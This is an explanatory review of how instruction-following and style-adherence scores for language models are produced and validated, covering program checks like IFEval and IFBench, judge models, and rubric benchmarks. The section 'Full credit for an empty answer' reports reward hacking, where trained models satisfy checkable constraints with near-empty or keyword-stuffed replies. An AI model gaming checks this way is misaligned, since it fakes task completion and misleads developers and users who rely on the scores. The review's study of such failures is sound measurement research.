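# Reliability and validity of automated scores for instruction following in language models

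## What an instruction-following score is and what it would need to show

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People steer it mostly by telling it what they want, such as a summary of a certain length or a reply in formal French. Instruction following is how well the model's responses do what those instructions ask, and style adherence is the part of it that concerns manner, such as warmth or formality. Developers report scores for both when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models. Computer programs and other language models produce most of these scores, so no person may have read the responses behind a published figure. Psychologists and educational testers have argued since at least the 1950s about what evidence is needed before anyone relies on a score for an unobservable quality, and most of the vocabulary for judging these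 newer scores comes from them.

### From an instruction to a published number

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer runs a customer-service chatbot under a standing instruction to answer warmly, in under 100 words and without lists. These three requirements are called constraints. To find out whether a revised version of the chatbot follows the instruction better than the old one, the developer writes 40 test prompts, which are messages of the kind a customer might send, and has both versions answer all 40. Each version, together with its settings, is a system under test. A second language model, the judge model, reads the 80 replies one at a time and rates each from 1 to 5, using a text called the judge instruction that describes what to look for. The new version averages 4.2 and the old one 4.0, so the developer announces better instruction following in the release notes.

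The announced improvement from an average of 4.0 to 4.2 over 40 replies is a gain of eight rating points, from 160 to 168. Eight replies that each rose from 4 to 5 would produce that gain, but so would two replies that rose from 1 to 5 while the other 38 stayed the same, and the developer would interpret those two results differently. The developer also can't tell from a 4 which constraint a reply broke, if any, because a warm reply of 104 words and a curt one of 60 could both earn it.

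The number depends on four of the developer's choices: what the judge model checks for, which scorer is used, the rating scale, and the 40 test prompts. Changing any of them could widen the gap between the two chatbots' scores, close it, or alter its meaning, even if neither chatbot changed.

### Four ways of scoring

The developer could have scored the replies in other ways. A program check is a short piece of code that tests a constraint directly, for example by counting the words in each reply and searching for bullet marks or numbered lines. It returns the same verdict on the same reply every time, but it cannot determine whether a reply is warm. A checklist breaks the instruction into yes-or-no criteria, such as "the reply has fewer than 100 words" or "the reply acknowledges the customer's trouble". A person or a judge model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score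 is the share of criteria met. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric, which is a set of criteria with any weights and level descriptions. An overall rating, the method in the example, is a single number that the scorer gives to the reply as a whole. In a comparison of two responses, the scorer sees the old and the new reply to the same test prompt and picks the better one, and the score is the percentage of wins.

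These methods can give different results for the same reply. Suppose the new version writes 104 warm words with no list. That reply fails a program check on length but meets two of the three criteria on a checklist with one criterion per constraint, and it may well get an overall rating of 4. It would probably win a comparison against a curt 60-word reply from the old version, although each broke exactly one constraint. A comparison also doesn't show whether either reply complied, since one would still win if both broke the length limit at 130 words.

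### Why automated scoring took over

For open-ended text, researchers traditionally relied on human raters. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed commonly cited work on judge models and found four recurring reasons given for using them instead: they can stand in for human judgment, they are capable evaluators, they scale, and they cost less. One person could rate the example's 80 replies in an afternoon, but a developer who repeats the test after every change, on thousands of prompts, would need a permanent staff of raters. Judge models avoid that expense, and program checks cost even less.

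In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching against a known answer, 17.1% used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings, with some using more than one method. The review covers tests of every ability and stops at 2024, so it very likely understates how much instruction-following scores now depend on judge models.

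The claim that a judge model can stand in for a person is the weakest of the four reasons. Early studies defended it by showing that judge models' scores correlated with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers often collected those ratings carelessly and then compared them with judge scores produced under different conditions. Their example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings of qualities such as fluency. The original raters scored five summaries together on a 1–5 scale. Later studies that checked judge models against those ratings used scales of 1–3 or 1–100 and had the judge model rate summaries singly or in pairs. One study gave no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one used the original definition but mixed in "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. Even if the two sets of scores correlate, it is unclear what they have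 in common.

### Construct, validity and reliability

The quality that a score claims to measure is its construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced the idea for human testing as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Here the attribute belongs to a chatbot, and the construct is instruction following. Cronbach and Meehl argued that testers need to investigate constructs whenever no outside standard fully captures the quality in question. In the chatbot's instruction, a word count is an adequate standard for the word limit, but warmth has no such standard. Customers' opinions, a trained rater's verdict and the developer's own taste are all partial evidence of it.

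Cronbach and Meehl also saw that a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first made it credible. People first had reason to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A judge model might one day be more trustworthy than the human labels (people's verdicts on responses or criteria) that developers check it against. Showing this would take evidence beyond the labels. For the thermometer, the evidence was that it gave steadier melting points than touch and that its readings fitted a working theory of heat.

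Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. Messick (1989), in the handbook chapter *Validity*, treated it as a single question about what a score means, whereas earlier writers had listed several separate kinds of validity. The usual definition today, from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use. Under this definition, the claim in the release notes needs support, and the score of 4.2 is neither valid nor invalid by itself. The claim "the new version follows instructions better" needs more evidence than "the new version gets higher ratings from this judge model on these prompts", and a promise to customers that replies will stay under 100 words needs a different kind of evidence.

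The example contains two claims that need support, because it uses one language model to judge another. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language model research in psychology, separates the model as a research tool from the model as the object of study. A tool has to be accurate at its task and robust to changes in wording. A claim about what a model is like needs evidence that the construct makes sense for that model and that the scores respond to that construct. The judge model is the tool and the chatbot is the object, so even a flawless judge model would not establish whether obedience on 40 customer messages amounts to instruction following.

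Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if the developer repeated the measurement under equally acceptable conditions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as consistency over replications and stress that no single definition of a replication is correct, so the investigator decides what may vary. The developer might have the same judge model rate the same 80 replies again, reword the judge instruction, switch to another judge model, have the chatbots answer again, or write 40 new test prompts. Each choice defines a different reliability, and a score can be reliable when the same judge rates the same replies again but unreliable when the prompts are new. Lee and Harris warn that an investigator who cares about consistency across occasions but computes a statistic from one sitting leaves out a source of error and will probably overestimate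 reliability.

### Two threats to validity

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 restatement of the unified view, Messick names two ways a score can mean something other than what people take it to mean, and says that both occur in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Suppose all 40 test prompts are simple questions with one-sentence answers. The chatbot would then have little reason to use a list, so its score would be weak evidence of whether it would follow the ban on lists when a customer asks for the seven steps to reset a router.

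Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test claims to measure. If the old version typically writes 60 words and the new one 95, both comply with the limit, but a judge model biased toward fuller answers will rate the new version higher. Messick calls this irrelevant easiness. Scores can also reflect irrelevant difficulty. For example, a reply to a test prompt about customs duties may be warm, short and free of lists but factually wrong, and a judge model may mark it down for the error. Whether that penalty is irrelevant depends on how the developer defines the construct. If "following the instruction" includes answering correctly, the penalty belongs in the score. Messick called the boundary between relevant and irrelevant variance contentious.

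Instruction following also affects scores on tests meant to measure other abilities. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format, so a model may lose marks on a mathematics test for a formatting error such as a misplaced bracket.

### Five sources of evidence

The educational testing tradition sorts the evidence for an interpretation into five sources. Applied to the chatbot they come out as follows.

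- Content: the test prompts and criteria should cover the situations and constraints that the instruction covers.
- Response process: the scorer should arrive at its rating by attending to warmth, length and lists, and not to general polish.
- Internal structure: the parts of the score should relate to one another as the construct implies, with two criteria for warmth, for instance, agreeing more with each other than with the word count.
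- Relations to other variables: the score should rise and fall with other measures of the same quality, and much less with measures of different ones.
- Consequences: what happens when people act on the score should bear out the claims made for it, which would fail if tuning the chatbot for higher ratings made it gush.

*Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) gives examples of validity evidence from an adult testing program. For evidence based on test content, expert teachers rated how well each question on a reading test measured its stated objective. On a six-point scale, 73% of the questions received a median rating of at least 4, and the rest were sent for revision or removal. For evidence based on relations to other variables, 178 students took the same program's reading and mathematics tests and a separate school-equivalency examination. Across the two examinations,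 scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 and 0.67 and scores in different subjects at 0.45 to 0.50, as expected if the tests distinguish reading from mathematics. These sources of evidence still have to be combined into a judgment of validity, and the measurement theorist Michael Kane's validity argument is one way to do that.

Developers of language model benchmarks do much less of this. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity, by a generous standard that accepted, for example, an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users intend. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

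### Reliable and still wrong

The judge model in the example could give a 5 to every warm reply, ignore length, and still produce the same 80 ratings when the developer reruns it on the same 80 replies. Its reliability would be perfect in that sense, but a new version that writes 130 warm words at a time would beat an old one that obeyed the limit. Lee and Harris explain that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. Classical test theory defines a "true score" as the average over replications, so an error that recurs in every replication becomes part of the true score and, if anything, makes the reliability figure look better.

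*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording or format and should have left the verdict alone. Others widened the claim or removed a hedge and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators decided which edits should change it. With cutoffs set so that all the judge models were about equally steady, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The judge models therefore behaved somewhat like one that always returns the same answer, which would score 100% and 0%. Overclaiming in science is a different construct from instruction following, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to it. The same design could still test instruction following, for example by adding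 ten words to a compliant 95-word reply so that it exceeds the word limit, then checking whether the rating drops.

A reliability statistic may also depend more on the replies than on the scorer. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-criterion checklists for which the correct verdicts were known by construction. Across 180 answers, the judge model was lenient, calling 10.4% of unmet criteria met (false acceptance) but only 0.1% of met criteria unmet (false rejection). Yet a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how coherently the ten criteria rank the answers, was nearly the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the error-free ones (0.5231). In simulations that held the judge model's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much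 the answers differed in quality.

A lenient judge model can still give a fair comparison, since adding half a point to both versions leaves the gap of 0.2 unchanged. An error biases the comparison when it favors one side, as happened in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026). The study concerned false assertions by AI agents working in a team, but the judge model was asked about any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison. A better judge model would not have helped, because the labels of three capable ones reproduced the error when scored in the same way.

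### Why low reliability limits validity

The dependence runs the other way too, and here there is a simple formula. Write each observed score X as a true score T plus an error E that is unrelated to anything else. Reliability, in its classical form, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. Now correlate X with some outside measure Y, for instance customers' own ratings of the same replies. The error contributes nothing to the way X and Y move together but does inflate the spread of X, so

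correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability.

Because no correlation exceeds 1, the ratings' expected correlation with customers' opinions can be no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, the limit is 0.7, however well the judge instruction captures warmth. If the reliability is 0.25, the limit is 0.5. Raising reliability raises this limit but doesn't guarantee a higher correlation, as the example of the judge model that ignores length shows.

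The formula applies to whichever score the claim rests on. Ratings of single replies can be noisy while an average over many replies is fairly steady, so a developer could distrust any one rating and still defend a difference between averages. The example doesn't establish whether 40 test prompts are enough to defend a difference of 0.2. It also leaves open whether a program would have agreed with the judge model about length and lists, what criteria would let two scorers agree on "warmly", and how often the judge model gets a single criterion wrong, and in which direction. Averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true, and some of the gap may come from longer replies. Another judge model, or the same one with a reworded instruction, might put the old version ahead. If the new version still leads after these checks, someone still has to show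 that a chatbot which is warm, brief and free of lists on these prompts is better at following instructions.

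## Checking instructions by computer program

A few lines of code can check whether the customer-service chatbot kept to its word limit and avoided lists. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, IFEval, entirely from constraints that a simple program can verify, because they thought human raters were too slow and expensive and judge models might be biased. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. IFEval became the most popular test of its kind.

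### How IFEval scores a response

IFEval has 541 test prompts and 25 types of constraint, each with a small program to check it. Some types set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid certain words, ban commas, or fix the closing phrase. Most types have blanks to fill in, such as the number in "at least N words". To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to a simple request, then used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed. They also used a language model to reword the remaining prompts, because otherwise a high score might show only that a system can handle one stock phrase. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

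Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, reproduces a prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a system responds with the line "Sure, here it is:" followed by a 298-word summary with three highlighted sections and no commas. The whole response has 302 words, and its only comma comes after "Sure".

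Strict matching runs each program only on the response as written. Loose matching also runs it on copies edited in one or more of three ways: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, deleting the first line, or deleting the last line. This makes eight versions, including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any version meets it.

| Constraint | As written | First line deleted | Strict verdict | Loose verdict |
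|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | 302 words | 298 words | met | met |
| No commas | one comma | no commas | unmet | met |
| At least three highlighted sections | three | three | met | met |

Accuracy per prompt counts a response as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, so this response fails under strict matching and passes under loose matching. Accuracy per constraint counts each constraint separately, so the response scores two out of three under strict matching and three out of three under loose matching. If the benchmark had only one other prompt, with a single constraint that the system met, strict accuracy would be 50% per prompt and 75% per constraint. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of constraints per prompt. A system that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes only 73% of three-constraint prompts.

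In the table, the response gets full credit under loose matching even though no single version of it meets all three constraints. Loose matching counts each constraint as met if any version meets it. The original is long enough but has a comma, and the copy without its first line has no comma but is two words short.

These choices affect published scores considerably, so an "IFEval score" is ambiguous by several points without a note on how it was computed. On the same set of responses, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt with strict matching and 85.4% per constraint with loose matching. For PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, the two figures were 43.1% and 59.1%. Inspect Evals averages all four accuracies into one headline figure, which would give GPT-4 81.3%, while the evaluation tool EvalScope uses strict accuracy per prompt as the main result. Another tool, context-bench, supports only 19 constraint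 types and counts any type it doesn't recognize as met.

### Repeatable errors

A program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same response, even when that verdict is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the system puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks make strict matching reject a response that any reader would accept. They introduced loose matching to reduce such false rejections, but concede that it probably adds false acceptances. For example, if the chatbot's 104-word reply opened with "So sorry to hear that!" on a separate line, it would pass the check for its limit of under 100 words, because loose matching would accept the 99 words left after deleting that line, even though the customer would receive all 104.

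Even counting words or sentences requires decisions that people can reasonably disagree about. A program that splits text at spaces counts "check-in" as one word, while a program that splits at every character other than a letter or digit counts it as two. The second program also counts "don't" as two words, so a reply close to a word limit could fail because of its contractions. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop counts two sentences in "Dr. Lee arrives on Monday."

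Other errors come from the test cases. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, documented several in IFEval. One prompt has "at least 6" where the checker's setting is "less than 6", so the checker passes only responses that disobey the prompt. Another prompt requires a certain number of "#" signs, which the checker cannot test. Rerunning the benchmark would not expose these faults.

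There is no good estimate of how often IFEval's programs reject correct responses or accept incorrect ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies from neighboring fields on automatic checkers used in training. It found that programs comparing a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while tests that run code more often err by accepting incorrect code. Strict matching resembles comparing an answer with a reference, at least where a constraint fixes an exact phrase or format.

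### New constraints and lower scores

IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, so a developer can train a model on them, and the model might then score well but still be poor at following new ones. To test this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, described in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types in seven groups: counting, ratios, words, sentences, formats, copying and a custom group. One type requires two statements for every question, and another forbids consecutive words that share a first letter. They attached most of the constraints to real user requests from an unreleased part of a collection of chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

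Many leading models had scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the older constraints, learning those constraints rather than the general skill. The drop alone doesn't show this, because the new constraints are also harder. For almost anyone, avoiding commas is easier than writing a paragraph in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet.

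Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, and the rewards came from programs like those that score the benchmark. In one experiment, some models were trained on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers. For "at most N sentences", for example, N ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range, so part of what they learned was specific to the numbers. In another experiment, adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training set raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores.

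Training on a wide variety of constraints improved performance somewhat on unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an earlier version of Tülu on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, though it still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

### What today's scores can separate

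The top IFEval scores are now high and close together. As of October 2026, the best score among the 151 models on LLM Reference's *IFEval* page is 96.8. LFM3-1.7B ranks second, with a score taken from its official model card, though it has only about 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. LLM Stats' *IFEval Leaderboard* puts Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% and its later Qwen3.7 Max at 94.3%. If both figures are accuracies per prompt, the gap is about four prompts out of 541. A few faulty test cases or a different choice among the four accuracies could produce a gap that size. LLM Reference also doesn't record who ran the test behind its top score, or with what software.

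A low score is still informative. If a chatbot's score falls from 95% to 80% after an update, the developer has almost certainly broken something, and the separate results for each constraint type will help locate the fault. A score near the maximum rules out gross failure on familiar constraints, but it can't be used to rank good systems and doesn't guarantee success when users word the same requests differently.

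IFBench scores still differ widely between systems. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, published results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of the same tester's index of general ability. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' own results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

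These results are harder to interpret than the first ones. IFBench's constraints were new to every model in July 2025, but its code, the 29 training types and their checkers have been public since then. A rise from below 50% to above 80% may reflect better general skill, training on similar constraints, or both. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says the benchmark has remained useful partly because developers have concentrated their training on coding and tool use. But some developers do train for instruction following, and their models show that a high score can hide problems.

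### Full credit for an empty answer

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave current models IFBench prompts with and without the added constraints. Three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation, which was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program correctly counted five numbers and gave the response full credit, but the judge models rated it 2.00. Across the models, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower ratings for the answer.

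Part of that pattern is unavoidable. The judge models rated each response against the request without the constraint, so they could mark down a stilted sentence that the constraint had made necessary. That doesn't account for the five numbers, since an explanation can easily contain exactly five. It also doesn't explain why the ratings fall when developers train a model against the checkers. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models, each before and after reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints. In all three pairs, the model obeyed more constraints after training but answered the requests less well. Pyatkin and colleagues had already published an extreme case, in which a model had to solve a flower shop's pricing problem in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and some highlighted text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never tried to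 solve the problem.

Yoon and colleagues then ran a controlled version of the training on five small systems. Rewarding them only for passing the checks raised their average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average rating of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Ratings fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where a system passed both before and after training, so responses can get worse without failing the checks. A second method added a bonus, within set bounds, for responses that were plausible answers to the request alone according to the untrained system. It raised the IFBench score only to 34.6%, but the average rating was 4.59.

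All ten trained systems were also tested on three other instruction-following benchmarks, whose rubrics cover the request as well as the constraints. The systems trained with the bonus, which had scored lower on IFBench, did better on these. They beat their untrained versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 of 45 for the systems trained on the checks alone. The systems were small and the rubric scores also contain errors, but this is direct evidence that a system can score higher on program-checked instructions while following instructions less well in the broader sense.

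### A narrow score with a known meaning

Critics say that such benchmarks measure whatever is easy to check, and their creators partly agree. Zhou and colleagues say they chose constraints that were easy to verify or common in practice. Pyatkin and colleagues dropped any constraint they couldn't easily pair with a program. They acknowledge that many constraints in real use can't be tested this way and that the ones they kept may seem "unnatural or contrived". Selecting constraints this way builds construct underrepresentation into the benchmarks. In the chatbot's case, the program checks would leave out warmth, the constraint customers are most likely to notice.

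Defenders of these checks argue that a narrow score with a known meaning is better than a broad score that is hard to interpret. Anyone can read the code that counts the words, rerun it with very little computing and see exactly why a response failed, whereas a judge model's 4 out of 5 could mean several things. For some uses, the narrow property is also what matters. If a company's software crashes whenever a response isn't valid JSON, a standard data format, the company needs to know what share of responses are valid.

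This reply is a good defense of an individual verdict, such as "this response has fewer than 100 words". It is a weaker defense of using a benchmark average to measure instruction following, as Yoon and colleagues note Artificial Analysis does by relying on IFBench's constraint scores alone. The defense weakens further when developers train systems on the checks. Meeting the constraints is a fair sign of following the whole instruction as long as systems try to answer the request. Once developers reward the checks themselves, two systems can earn the same score even if one gives useful answers and the other gives five numbers. The Claude models' low scores on IFBench are also ambiguous, since the models might overlook constraints or might prioritize answering the request when the two conflict.

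One remedy is to keep the programs and add a check for what they miss. In *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a training method for instruction following, a response is rewarded only if it passes the constraint checks and a separate check that it fulfills the instruction's purpose. The five numbers and the repeated keywords would have failed this second check. But word counts and text searches cannot determine whether a response fulfills a purpose, so the second check requires the kind of judgment that Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to avoid.

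## Turning an instruction into a rubric

When scoring a response takes judgment as well as counting, scorers who give an overall rating must decide how much credit partial compliance deserves, and they often disagree. A checklist reduces this disagreement by having them judge one criterion at a time.

### Yes-or-no questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One expert prepared the questions for each instruction, and a second reviewed them until both agreed that every question was clear and contained a single requirement. The score is the share of all questions answered "yes", so instructions with more questions count for more. IFEval's accuracy per constraint is calculated the same way.

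One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its rubric has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten different customers and whether five are positive and five negative. A response with nine reviews fails both, so it loses two of the eight points for one missing review. The question about ten reviews from ten customers also combines two requirements, even though two experts had approved it.

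Splitting the instructions into questions helped people agree. Three experts scored five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, both with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and with the questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of scores to determine which of two responses was better, or whether they tied. They measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 for the overall ratings and 0.532 for the questions. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the experts always gave the overall rating first, to keep the questions from influencing it, and so already knew the responses when they reached the questions.

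### Good and bad criteria

Suppose the developer extends the customer-service chatbot's standing instruction to read: "Answer warmly, in under 100 words and without lists. If the customer reports a fault, suggest one thing to try and give the support line's number." A customer writes that a new router keeps losing its connection. The developer might write these four criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Assessment | Better version |
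|---|---|---|
| The reply has fewer than 100 words. | Good: it has one requirement, which the instruction states, and a clear boundary. | No change |
| The reply has an appropriate tone. | Vague: scorers can disagree about "appropriate", and the instruction specifies warmth. | The reply acknowledges the customer's trouble. |
| The reply suggests one thing to try and gives the support line's number. | Bundled: a reply that does one of these gets the same verdict as a reply that does neither. | Two separate criteria |
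| The reply apologizes for the fault. | Never requested: a reply can be warm without an apology. | Delete it |

Scorers will probably agree more often on the better version of the criterion, whether a reply acknowledges the customer's trouble, than on the vague one. But acknowledging the trouble is only one part of warmth, and a curt reply could do it in four words. Making a criterion more reliable in this way can increase construct underrepresentation.

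Splitting an instruction into criteria also has no natural stopping point. "Suggests one thing to try" could become two criteria, one for making a suggestion and one for making only one. More criteria give a more detailed diagnosis, but they give that part of the instruction more influence on the total score.

The requirements about faults don't apply when a customer asks about opening hours, so that test prompt needs a different rubric. InFoBench and many later benchmarks therefore have a separate rubric for every prompt.

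### Rubrics written by experts

He, Li and colleagues (2025) paid experts to write both the prompts and the rubrics for *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta. Its 1,645 prompts include single messages with at least six requirements, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations under a standing instruction like the chatbot's. The rubrics average 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the type of prompt, and have at most 20.

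The same expert wrote each prompt and its rubric, and other people then reviewed the rubric several times. Having one person write both reduces the risk that the rubric writer misunderstands the prompt. But the expert may add a requirement to the rubric that they intended but left out of the prompt, and reviewers have to catch it.

At least one criterion still bundled several requirements after the review. For a prompt about hiking trails, it required each trail's name to be in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response had bold headers without italics or underlining, so it received the same "no" that a response with no headers would have. That may be fair if the user wanted exactly that format, but the verdict doesn't show how close the response came.

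He et al. kept only the prompts that a language model had failed, to make the benchmark hard. This filter may also favor prompts with overly strict criteria, because a good response to such a prompt is more likely to count as a failure. A response must meet every criterion to pass, so one unfair criterion is enough to fail it.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) identified faults in 85 existing rubrics from five sources. Experts wrote the rubrics in AdvancedIF and in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for AI research agents, while automated methods produced those in WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics. Three experts wrote open-ended criticisms of a first batch of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of faults from these criticisms. The three experts revised the list, used it to label the next batch, noted anything it didn't cover and revised it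 again. They stopped after four rounds, when they agreed that no new faults were appearing.

The resulting list has eight failure modes. The table shows how common each was and how well GPT-5.2 detected it on 50 human-labeled rubrics. The detection score, F1, combines the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

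| Failure mode | What is wrong | Expert-written rubrics | Generated rubrics | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A word such as "clear" has no definition or example | 53% | 87% | 0.86 |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 26% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | A factual check has no reference answer, source or limit | 42% | 47% | 0.44 |
| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric scores the wrong thing or is stricter than the prompt | 63% | 20% | 0.75 |
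| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | 47% | 37% | 0.69 |
| Redundant | Two criteria score the same thing | 26% | 23% | 0.64 |
| Low signal | Good and bad responses get similar scores | 21% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Hackable | A poor response can easily get a top score | 0% | 13% | 0.00 |

The percentages appear to come from only about 20 expert-written and 30 generated rubrics, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that experts write more precise criteria than language models do but are more likely to add requirements that aren't in the prompt. Even these findings depend on the annotators' judgment. Two annotators labeling the same rubric agreed 87% of the time on average (with an average kappa of 0.64), but only 80% of the time about whether it was misaligned or rigid.

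The best detection score, GPT-5.2's 0.86 for subjective wording, is almost the same as the score of about 0.85 that a detector would get by flagging every rubric, because such wording is so common. GPT-5.2 correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics. Qi and colleagues also tried three indirect signals, such as whether different judge models using the same rubric prefer the same responses. The best of these scored 0.72 for ungrounded criteria and 0.40 for hackable rubrics. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the test rubrics, so the detectors would probably do worse on new ones.

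*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the list to medical benchmarks. It separates faults in one criterion, such as subjective wording, from faults in the whole rubric, such as a missing criterion. A reviewer who only reads the criteria one at a time can't find a missing one.

The number of faults in a rubric is a poor measure of how much harm they do. In two of the generated sources, rubrics that led a judge model to disagree with human preferences had 3.66 faults on average, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation between the number of faults and disagreement was only 0.16. This weak correlation is unsurprising, since leaving out the main requirement can do more damage than including three redundant criteria.

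### Human-written and model-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a rubric more directly, by changing the rubric and keeping the judge model the same. The benchmark has 1,147 comparisons, each with an instruction, two responses and a label for the one that people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their work. Most rubrics have four to six criteria.

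Seven judge models picked the preferred response 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with human-written rubrics. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each model's accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human-written rubrics than with its own.

Generating more criteria didn't close the gap between generated and human-written rubrics. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own full rubrics, but 75.4% with only two criteria taken at random from each human-written rubric.

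Two features of the benchmark limit what we can conclude about instruction following from the gap. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long or had more attractive formatting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs. Also, only 8.8% of the comparisons, about 100, are classed as instruction following. On these, with one method of writing and applying rubrics, human-written rubrics raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 74.2% to 85.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. These gains of 8 and 11 points are much smaller than the overall gap. On safety comparisons, the same two judge models gained more than 60 points.

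A likely explanation is that instruction-following prompts state most of their requirements, so a language model can copy them into a rubric. Zhang and colleagues found that models have more trouble with unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly visitors.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria generated by five methods with human-written ones. The methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria had no human-written match. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh because some may have been sensible. Three of the methods wrote more than 13 criteria per instruction on average, compared with four to six written by humans, so many were bound to have no match.

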